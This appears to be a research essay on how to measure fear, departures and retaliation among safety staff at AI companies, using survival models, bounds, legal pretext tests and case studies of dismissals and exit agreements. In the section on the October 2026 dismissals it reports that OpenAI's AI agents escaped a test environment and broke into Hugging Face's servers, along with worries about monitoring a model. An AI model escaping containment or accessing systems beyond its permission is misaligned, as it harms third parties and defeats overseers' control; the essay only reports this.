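Here λ₀(*t*) is the exit rate of the comparison group, and *s* is 1 for safety staff and 0 for others. The hazard ratio is exp(β). A ratio of 2 means that at any given length of service, safety staff leave at twice the rate of their colleagues. The researcher can add terms for seniority, kind of job and calendar month, since people may wait for shares to vest or leave in a wave when a rival is hiring. Someone who transfers counts towards each team only for the months spent there. Someone who joined in 2021 but first appears on a 2024 roster should enter the analysis in 2024, because colleagues who joined at the same time but left before then are missing from the data.

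Safety teams are small, which limits what can be learned from the model. In a hypothetical year, 6 of 30 safety staff and 30 of 300 other researchers leave. The exit rate is twice as high on the safety team, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 4.8, so the gap could be due to chance. Data from several years or several companies would narrow the interval.

A high ratio would still not show that worry drove people out, because safety researchers may receive more outside offers than their colleagues. Some worried employees also work outside safety teams. Records of where people went help a little. Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. A dataset should distinguish a move like that from a move to a rival's product team, and a survival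 model can estimate a separate rate for each kind of exit.

### What leavers would have done had they stayed

Departures can also mislead anyone who studies only the people who remain. Suppose two similar divisions each have 100 worried staff. Managers in division B publicly sideline someone who objected to a launch, and division A has no such incident. Over the next year, 90 people stay in A, and 27 of them (30%) raise a concern. In B, 75 stay, and 15 of them (20%) raise a concern. Fear among those who stayed could explain the gap of 10 percentage points. Departures could also explain it, because the incident seems to have driven out 15 extra people, who may have been the ones most likely to speak.

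The economist David Lee published a method in 2009 that shows how much these departures could matter. Lee bounds compare only the people who would have stayed in either case. In B these are the 75 who did stay, provided that the incident did not persuade anyone to stay who would otherwise have left. In A they are 75 of the 90, but nobody knows which 75, so the researcher works out both extremes:

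- If the other 15 all raised concerns, the 75 account for only 12 of the 27, or 16%.
- If none of the other 15 raised a concern, the 75 account for all 27, or 36%.

The rate in B was 20%, so the incident's effect on people who would have stayed anyway lies between a rise of 4 percentage points and a fall of 16. These figures are compatible with either a large chilling effect among the remaining staff or none. Without the incident, the 15 extra leavers would have stayed in B and raised between 0 and 15 concerns.

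If the researcher knows who raised concerns in the year before the incident, she can narrow the range by doing the calculation separately for past objectors and everyone else, and taking a weighted average. The method also assumes that the two divisions would otherwise have behaved alike, and that the incident pushed people only towards leaving. An engineer who had planned to resign might stay to support the sidelined colleague. If many people did that, the bounds would be wrong.

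### Counts of departures since 2024

The best-known count of safety staff leaving an AI company dates from August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, said that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his figures and named ten other people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

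If the count was right, about 14 of 30 people left within months, far above ordinary turnover for engineers. But both numbers were approximate, and they came from one critic of OpenAI who had left the company four months earlier. Without a list of the 30, nobody can check who belonged to the group or whether new recruits had joined it. After OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, some of its members moved to similar projects on other teams, and other staff worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record but gave no headcount.

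The number of departures is also weak evidence of fear. Kokotajlo described them as "people sort of individually giving up", which sounds more like futility. He also spoke of a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, but he could not give everyone's reasons for leaving. The number alone is consistent with fear, futility or better offers elsewhere.

SignalFire (2025), an annual report on technology careers, highlighted Anthropic's 80% retention rate for people hired over the previous two years. Fortune (2025) gave the rates for Google DeepMind and OpenAI as 78% and 67%. Engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to 1.

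The retention rates are hard to compare because they depend on when each company hired. Suppose staff at two companies leave at the same rate of 15% a year. About 92% of recruits who joined one company six months ago will still be there, compared with about 78% of those who joined the other 18 months ago. A survival model removes this problem by comparing people with the same length of service.

The ratios of moves have a similar weakness if they count people rather than rates. If a company with 3,000 engineers and another with 500 each lose 1% to the other, 30 people go one way and 5 the other, a ratio of 6 to 1 even though engineers at both are equally likely to switch. The ratios are still large enough to make a real preference for Anthropic plausible. If worried engineers were the most likely to move there, the share of worried engineers would have fallen at OpenAI and DeepMind and risen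 at Anthropic, without changing the total number in the industry. SignalFire did not record beliefs, so its data cannot show whether this happened.

SignalFire's 2026 report gives no retention rates for individual AI companies, and news coverage of that year's moves suggests many motives besides safety. Axios listed pay, shares ahead of a possible stock market listing, computing power and influence over what gets built. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. She then reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. A count of senior researchers changing jobs would include her, but it would not show how many left over safety.

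Some departures in 2026 concerned safety. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A departure dataset would record Coxon's exit but would not distinguish those colleagues from anyone else who stayed.

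### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at those companies (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he once played down the risks so he could keep doing work he loved, and he asks researchers to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be leading humanity towards disaster. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safe AI.

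One objection is that the call would worsen selection. In the earlier illustration, if it doubled the rate at which worried staff leave the company from 25% to 50%, the worried share after a year would be 25.2% instead of 33.2%. If it also put off worried applicants, so that only 10% of replacements were worried, the share would fall to 22.6%. The people who follow such advice are also unlikely to be typical. They may well be the ones most willing to object, and then internal warnings would fall even faster than the worried share.

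Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion had earlier argued that it is good for some safety researchers to have access to what is going on at top companies, even in a largely ceremonial role, but doubted that safety research there is merely ceremonial.

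Much of the disagreement is about what safety staff can achieve from inside. If their objections can delay a launch, every departure removes a possible check. If managers ignore them, little is lost when they leave, and they may do more good at an outside evaluator or a non-profit. Bengio quotes Coxon's view that a kind of fatalism kept colleagues in their jobs, which suggests that a sense of futility is common. The effect of a departure also depends on whether the company can replace the person. If it quickly hires someone less worried to do the same work, it loses a critic without slowing down. If it can't find a replacement, it might slow down or go ahead with less safety work.

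Under Ishual and Bagiński's proposal, worried researchers could say publicly what they think of the race. Those who did so without resigning would give outsiders a better idea of how many worried people work at the company, but they would have to accept whatever penalty their employer imposed.

The letter also makes fear harder to measure. If internal warnings fall after October 2026, it may be because worried staff took Bengio's advice. To check, a researcher would need to follow everyone on a roster from before 8 October, including those who left.

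## Penalties: testing whether staff were punished for raising concerns

A roster that follows everyone on a team may show that an engineer left two months after she objected to a launch. To call her departure a penalty, a researcher would have to establish four things:

1. She acted on a safety worry, for example by writing to the board.
2. The people who decided what happened to her knew that she had acted.
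3. She then bore a cost, such as dismissal, a formal warning or the loss of a project.
4. She would not have borne that cost if she had kept quiet.

After a dismissal, people seldom dispute that the employee raised a concern or that she was penalized. Showing that the employer knew about the concern is difficult if she raised it anonymously, or if her manager knew but somebody else made the decision. Most arguments are about whether she was dismissed because of the concern, since an employer can nearly always point to another reason. People who raise concerns break rules and miss deadlines like anyone else, and some raise a concern in a way that itself breaks a rule.

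### How American courts look for pretext

Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but several laws forbid dismissal in retaliation for certain complaints. Courts often assess retaliation claims using a method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a Supreme Court discrimination case. The employee first offers some evidence that she made a protected complaint, that her employer acted against her, and that the two are linked. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for its action. To win, the employee must show that this reason is a pretext, meaning it is not the real one.

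A researcher can begin by checking how soon the penalty followed the complaint. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that if timing is the only evidence of a link, the gap must be very short, and that a gap of 20 months suggested no link at all. It also held that an employer's going ahead with something it was already considering before the complaint is no evidence of retaliation. A researcher should therefore find out when the company began investigating an employee, as well as when it dismissed them.

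The treatment of comparable staff is often better evidence. If a company says it dismissed an engineer for sharing a document, the relevant comparison is with how it treated people who shared similar documents but had never raised a concern. Courts want these people to resemble her in relevant ways, such as which rule they broke and how seriously, and many employees cannot find anyone similar enough.

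Employers also weaken their case by changing their explanation. If an employer cites budget cuts in the dismissal letter and poor performance in court, a jury has grounds to doubt both reasons. Adding detail to the first explanation does not count as changing it, however. And many courts ask only whether the employer honestly believed its reason, so managers who punish an engineer because they sincerely but wrongly believe she leaked a secret have treated her unfairly but have not retaliated.

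Laws differ on how strong the link between the complaint and the harm must be. Under the main federal law against workplace discrimination, an employee who alleges retaliation must show that she would have avoided the harm if she had not complained (the fourth point in the list above). Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of corporate fraud, she need only show that her report contributed to the decision. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. A researcher could record both whether the complaint contributed to the decision and whether the decision would have been the same without it, since staff may be frightened even if a colleague's criticism only added to existing reasons for acting against her.

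Unlike courts, researchers can include concerns that no law protects, and they can call a case 40% likely to be a penalty instead of ruling for one side. They can also ask someone to judge how serious the alleged misconduct was without telling them who had raised concerns. Their great disadvantage is that they cannot compel a company to hand over its files.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

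In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* identified them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, from the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. OpenAI fired them after an internal investigation, but Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

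Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview that June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. Colleagues and some leaders mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Leaders then made clear they were unhappy, and HR gave him a formal warning.

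Several months later OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over a different document, on preparedness, safety and security measures, which he had shared with some outside researchers. He said that this was normal practice at the company and that he had removed anything sensitive first. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timeline, a goal of solving alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) within four years. That goal is not quite the same as an internal date for AGI, but it is close enough that the line was a weak reason to dismiss him, if the document contained nothing else sensitive.

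On his account, the first three points are clear. He went to the board, the formal warning shows that the company knew, and he lost his job. He also says OpenAI told him explicitly that it would have warned him rather than dismissed him if he had not written the memo. If someone with authority did say that, the fourth point is settled too.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. In July 2024 a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. The two sides contradict each other about the cause of his departure, and the public has only Aschenbrenner's recollection of what people told him in private.

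The timing could support either side. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the dismissed employee had shared the document about six months before he was fired. That delay looks suspicious if managers had known about it all along and acted only after the trouble with the board, but not if investigators had only just found it.

OpenAI may also have had a motive that had little to do with safety. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who did not sign the letter calling for Sam Altman to return as chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023, and The Decoder described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had been involved in the removal. Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him what he had been doing at that time and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. If OpenAI wanted to remove people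 who had been on the other side of that dispute, its stated reason for dismissing him could be a pretext even if the memo played no part in the decision.

A few documents would do much to settle the matter, including the text of the formal warning, any notes from the dismissal meeting, and the version of the document that the outside researchers received. Izmailov's case could also help. If he shared something comparable but had never annoyed the leadership, his dismissal would suggest that sharing alone was enough to get someone fired.

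### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and let researchers from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records. They published their report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

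Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that on 8 October the three published a four-page letter to two of the company's safety bodies and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about worries over whether anyone could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company. They feared that it would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's work.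 They also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which is a separate question from whether the dismissals were penalties.

Each of them gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
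- Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department never completed her request to remove it.

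OpenAI first said, on 1 October, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted a memo that an unnamed research leader sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. The leader strongly agreed with the three's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October the company said publicly that it had acted after "a thorough investigation", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also quoted the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR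 that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It also reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. On 23 October, the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) carried a Wall Street Journal investigation that said the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

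Six days later, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case. Constantin (2026) summarised their letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that was a reason to dismiss them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November.

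### Testing the two accounts

OpenAI's stated reasons are vague, but they have not clearly shifted. A company could describe both unauthorised messages to an outsider and an unauthorised look at an executive's inbox as mishandling sensitive information, and it could have different evidence against each person. The three people's accounts are also compatible. The closest thing to an inconsistency is that Korbak says OpenAI blamed his contact with METR, while the company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Its statement to NPR that the violations "went beyond" such work suggests that the contact was at least part of the case.

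Both sides could be right about the facts. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders, and that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything. OpenAI says they broke its procedures. Someone could remove every secret from a document and still break a rule requiring a colleague to approve it first. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI normally dismisses people for breaking such a rule.

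The dismissals came weeks after the METR report, which is consistent with retaliation. But they also came a month after The Information's article, and a company that thought it had a leak would probably check who had been talking to outsiders. The alleged bugging would be another reason to enforce rules more strictly. If OpenAI was already stricter with everyone by late September, the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation.

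| Unresolved fact | What would favour OpenAI | What would favour the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the investigation | A leak or security alert started it, and it covered many staff | It began with these three, after they had criticised the company or helped METR |
| Procedures for outside contact | A written rule clearly covered the chats with Greenblatt | Managers had approved such contact, or the rule was unclear |
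| Content of the chats | Model designs or other secrets | General discussion, or material already cleared for METR and Redwood |
| The executive's inbox | Logs show that Wang opened messages with no work reason | Logs show no such use, and her request to remove the access is on file |
| Comparable staff | OpenAI dismissed people who broke the same rules and had raised no concerns | Such people received warnings or nothing |

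The comparison with other staff is the most useful of these because it directly addresses the fourth point. Korbak and Balesni could be compared with other employees who used disappearing messages for work, and Wang with other people who had leftover access to an inbox. The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times account of two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. It would help to know what happened to those two employees.

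Disappearing messages make it harder for anyone to establish what was said in the chats. Security-minded people use them routinely, and so do people with something to hide. Employees who are afraid of their employer may also use them, and so lose evidence that could have cleared them.

A third contested dismissal at OpenAI came to light in February 2026. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company dismissed a top safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Repeated disputes like these give some reason for suspicion. But they became news because the employees had criticised the company, and nobody has a matching list of OpenAI employees who were dismissed over leaks or discrimination and had never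 criticised it. As with departures whose reason is unknown, a researcher should mark all three disputes as unresolved and run the analysis twice, once counting them as penalties for raising concerns and once not.

### What a handful of dismissals can prove

Even with complete records, a single company might dismiss too few people for a clear result. For example, a company might employ 3,000 people, 100 of whom have openly raised safety concerns. If it dismissed 3 of those 100 (3%) and 30 of the other 2,900 (about 1%) in one year, outspoken staff would be nearly three times as likely to lose their jobs, but that difference would be based on only three dismissals among them.

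If speaking out made no difference and the 33 dismissals fell on staff at random, the outspoken group would have 1.1 dismissals on average and a 9% to 10% chance of three or more. Most researchers would not treat such a result as firm evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 9.3, so the data are compatible with both no extra risk and a ninefold risk.

A lack of firm evidence would therefore offer little reassurance. Even if outspoken staff faced three times the usual risk of dismissal, the company would have to dismiss at least four of them in a year for the result to pass the 5% significance threshold, and that would happen less than 40% of the time. Five companies with the same figures would together have 15 dismissals among 500 outspoken staff and 150 among 14,500 others. The interval would then run from about 1.7 to 4.9, and chance would no longer be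 a plausible explanation.

The calculation also assumes that each dismissal is a separate event. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang at about the same time, so their cases are statistically closer to one event than to three. If the three dismissals in the example came from a single investigation, the result would be even weaker.

A researcher must also decide who counts as outspoken before finding out who lost their job. People often become known as critics only because they lost their jobs and then wrote about it, while colleagues who said the same things and kept their jobs stay unknown. If one of the three dismissed critics became known that way, excluding that person leaves 2 dismissals among 99 critics, and the ratio falls to about 2.

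More data would not correct for differences in how many chances employees have to break a rule. An employee who briefs outside evaluators handles sensitive material with outsiders every week, and so has many more chances to break a rule about it than someone who works only on code. Safety staff probably do more of this work than others. A fair test would compare staff who raised concerns with colleagues who raised none but have just as much outside contact, such as those who deal with business partners.

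### Retaliation rates in other industries

The best-known figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 paper by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales that identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among employees who did so under their own names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. That percentage is based on self-reports from a few dozen people at most. All of them had exposed something serious enough to lead to a shareholder lawsuit, so it is a poor estimate of the risk in raising a smaller concern, such as asking a manager why a test took three days.

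Beri and Baker confirmed retaliation in 17 of their 30 cases and could not rule it out in three more, which gives a range of 57% to 67%. Harassment was the most common form (27% to 37%), followed by unjust termination (20% to 30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half the sample, had little or no effect on 23% to 40%, and helped 17% to 30%. With only 30 cases, chance alone could move the retaliation rate by more than 15 percentage points in either direction.

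Surveys can reach people whose cases never made the news. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of companies and compliance professionals, asks employees across the economy whether they have seen misconduct, whether they reported it and what happened next. In its 2021 report, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. It seems unlikely that employers became so much harsher in about three years, and some of the rise may come from changes in who took part or how they answered. The survey also counts many acts milder than dismissal as retaliation, and relies on employees to judge their managers' motives.

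None of these rates can be used to estimate an AI engineer's risk of retaliation, because the studies count different people and different penalties. Lists of known whistleblowers can also overstate the risk, because retaliation itself helps make people known. People whose managers fixed the problem are especially unlikely to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees raise concerns and their employers punish 100 of them. If 30% of the punished and 2% of the others come to public attention, the list contains 30 people who suffered retaliation and 18 who did not. The retaliation rate on the list is 62.5%, close to Beri and Baker's figure, but the true rate is 10%.

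Known cases can also make speaking up look safer than it is, because people who expect the worst treatment keep quiet. In another hypothetical example, 100 worried staff are hard to replace and face a 5% risk of punishment if they speak, while 400 are easier to replace and face a 30% risk. All 100 of the hard-to-replace staff speak, but only 20 of the others do. The company punishes about 11 of the 120 who spoke, or 9%. If all 500 had spoken, it would have punished about 125, or 25%. Confidential settlements lower the observed rate further because they hide some punishments.

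### Six named technology whistleblowers

AIWI followed its six named technology whistleblowers after they spoke out. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and each case led to some change there. Two of the six describe clear penalties at work. Timnit Gebru had her manager's approval for a paper on the risks of AI, but Google executives blocked its publication and pushed her out. Google, however, said it had accepted her resignation. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which then put him under surveillance and imposed sanctions on him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but is still out of work.

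The other four people's experiences varied more. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. Shane Jones raised concerns about Microsoft's AI image generator, and Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm from its products. Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth about $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Three of the six later founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticised.

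AIWI chose its 22 published cases, named and anonymous, after reviewing more than 70, and it did not ask the companies for their side. Only Kokotajlo worked at a company whose main business was training frontier models. All six complained internally first, which may be the most useful finding for measurement. By the time someone goes to a regulator or a journalist, managers often know who is unhappy, so the second of the four points may be easier to establish than it seems. That knowledge also lets an employer guess the source of a later anonymous disclosure.

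### Penalties that leave no record

Counting only dismissals would have missed about half of the retaliation in Beri and Baker's sample. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that smaller acts can also count as retaliation if they might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining. For example, the Court said that a supervisor who excludes an employee from a weekly training lunch that is important for her career may have retaliated, although simply not inviting her to lunch usually isn't retaliation.

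At a frontier AI company, managers could leave a critic out of launch meetings, give her less computing power, delay her papers or move her to a project nobody cares about. They might not mean any of this as punishment. A manager who finds someone tiring may simply stop inviting her. Each decision has an ordinary explanation, and personnel files would show at most a slower promotion.

Companies hold data that could reveal a pattern, including calendar invitations, allocations of computing power, project assignments, performance ratings and promotion dates. In an illustrative case, an engineer received 12 invitations to planning meetings a month before she objected to a launch and 5 a month afterwards. Colleagues in similar jobs who did not object went from 12 to 11, so she lost 6 more invitations a month than they did. One case proves little, since her project may have ended or she may have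 asked to attend fewer meetings, but the same gap across 50 objectors would be hard to explain in these ways.

The researcher should also look at the months before each objection. If an engineer's invitations had already been falling from 20 to 12 when she spoke up, she may have objected partly because she was losing influence, and the later fall might have happened even if she had said nothing. An outside reviewer could do this with counts alone, without reading anyone's messages, but the company would have to agree to share the counts.

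Some penalties happen outside the company. A former manager at one AI company may tell a friend at another that an applicant is difficult, and the friend may then turn her down. She would not know why, and neither company would have a record of the reason.

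## Confidentiality agreements and whistleblower rules: what happens when they change

Contracts that penalize staff for speaking leave a written record, unlike private criticism of an employee between managers at two companies. Staff at technology companies commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when they join, and some AI company staff have had to sign a non-disparagement agreement when they left. When a company drops such a clause, or a new law overrides it, a researcher can compare what people said before and after the change.

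### How an unenforced clause can silence people

Schauer's reasoning implies that people respond to the penalty they expect. A clause that no court would uphold therefore deters a former employee as much as a valid one if she doesn't know it is invalid, and finding out means paying a lawyer.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes an employment lawyer who advised companies to have all staff sign NDAs, because a strong letter about the agreement may be enough to make someone take down a bad online review. It also describes a former technology intern who spoke on a podcast about racism at work, then remembered her NDA and asked the host to remove the episode, though no one had sent her a letter.

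Companies sometimes enforce these contracts. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, published a critical memoir, and the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her at a London event months later, theatrically sealing her lips when the conversation came close to the subject of Facebook. A case this public could raise the penalty that thousands of other people expect for speaking out.

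The best experimental evidence concerns noncompete clauses, which forbid people to work for a competitor. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on behalf of a finance company. They randomized whether the contract had a noncompete, and whether the clause was prominent or appeared on page seven. They required that nobody enforce the clause. A competing company then offered the recruiters work.

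The clause made no detectable difference until the first company reminded its departing recruiters of their obligations. After that, recruiters with a prominent clause moved to the competitor 36% less often than those with no clause, and those with a hidden clause 52% less often. The effect appeared even in states where noncompetes are unenforceable. Half of those who opened a contract with a hidden clause had spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page, so many probably learned of the clause from the reminder. When the first company later released some recruiters from the clause early, again at random, they were 20% more likely to apply for a job at a competitor than those not yet released.

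Every contract in the experiment included an NDA, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of NDAs, and freelance recruiters have far less at stake than AI researchers. But the results suggest that a study of AI companies should record both what staff signed and when they last heard about their obligations, which for many will be the week they leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes several of its terms, and the news site Vox obtained others. By 2024 they were severe:

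- The signer could never again criticise OpenAI, even using public information.
- She could not tell anyone what the agreement said.
- If she broke it, she was liable for all the damage that OpenAI suffered, with no upper limit.
- If she had vested shares, she had to sign within 60 days to keep them.

The last term, which dated from 2019, gave the others much of their force because OpenAI's staff often received most of their pay in shares. In at least two cases, the company gave people seven days to sign. When one man hired a lawyer instead, OpenAI told him he could not take part in its future share sales unless he signed. Because the company was private, he would have had few other ways to sell his shares.

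Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. He risked losing equity that TIME put at about $2 million and that he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he kept the right to criticise OpenAI using public information.

Vox revealed the exit agreement on 17 May and reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' shares.

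On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. This meant Kokotajlo would keep his shares. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, except in mutual agreements, where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of former staff.

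If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, no one lost equity for speaking, but according to the LessWrong post, more than 500 people may have signed away their right to criticise the company.

The post found only five people who had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. One former employee said the number might be so low because the company's email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. This person had asked for permission before telling anyone. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, replied that about half a dozen former staff she already knew, and many others, had told her they had been released. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier did not always receive it, but could get a release by asking. Piper's account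 suggests that OpenAI released many people, though a researcher who relied on public announcements would have put the share at 1%.

The clause's effect is harder to judge. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed an agreement containing it, argued that enforcing it would have made OpenAI look terrible, so its effect depended on how constrained each person felt. Some may never have noticed it. Another signer, who had gone on to work at METR, could not recall ever weighing the financial penalties in a decision. This person thought other forces did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: ordinary NDAs cover anything a person learned inside, companies can quietly make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there, and many researchers want outsiders to see them as neutral experts.

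If that experience was typical, lifting the ban would have changed little. But people who discuss such things on a public forum are probably less frightened than most, and anyone who still felt bound had good reason to stay out of the discussion.

### State laws that narrowed NDAs

Stronger evidence comes from outside AI. Workers in industries where NDAs are common give their employers better reviews, which could mean either that NDAs hide bad news or that good employers happen to use them. To find out, Sockin and colleagues studied three state laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal certain kinds of wrongdoing:

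- **California**, from 1 January 2019, covered all unlawful acts in the workplace. It named non-disparagement agreements explicitly and applied to contracts that people had already signed.
- **New Jersey**, from 18 March 2019, covered claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment, in new contracts only.
- **Illinois**, from 1 January 2020, covered unlawful employment practices, in new contracts that the employer had imposed as a condition of the job.

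All three laws left trade secrets protected and banned retaliation. The main outcome was the one-to-five-star rating that current and former staff gave employers on the review site Glassdoor between January 2015 and June 2021.

Comparing ratings before and after each law would mislead, because ratings may change for other reasons. Around December 2018, for example, Glassdoor altered its review form in a way that let fewer people hide their job titles, just as California's law was about to start. But the new form affected reviewers in every state. Difference-in-differences takes advantage of this by subtracting the change in states without a new law from the change in states with one:

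effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

*A* is the average rating in states with a new law and *B* the average elsewhere, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Industries | States with a new law | Other states | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDAs common | 3.60 to 3.50 (−0.10) | 3.58 to 3.54 (−0.04) | −0.06 |
| NDAs rare | 3.40 to 3.42 (+0.02) | 3.38 to 3.36 (−0.02) | +0.04 |

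In industries where NDAs are common, ratings fell by 0.10 in states with a new law, but they would probably have fallen by 0.04 anyway, so the estimated effect is −0.06. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, ratings in both groups of states would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers check whether ratings in the two groups moved together before it. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but they don't rule out later events that affect only one group.

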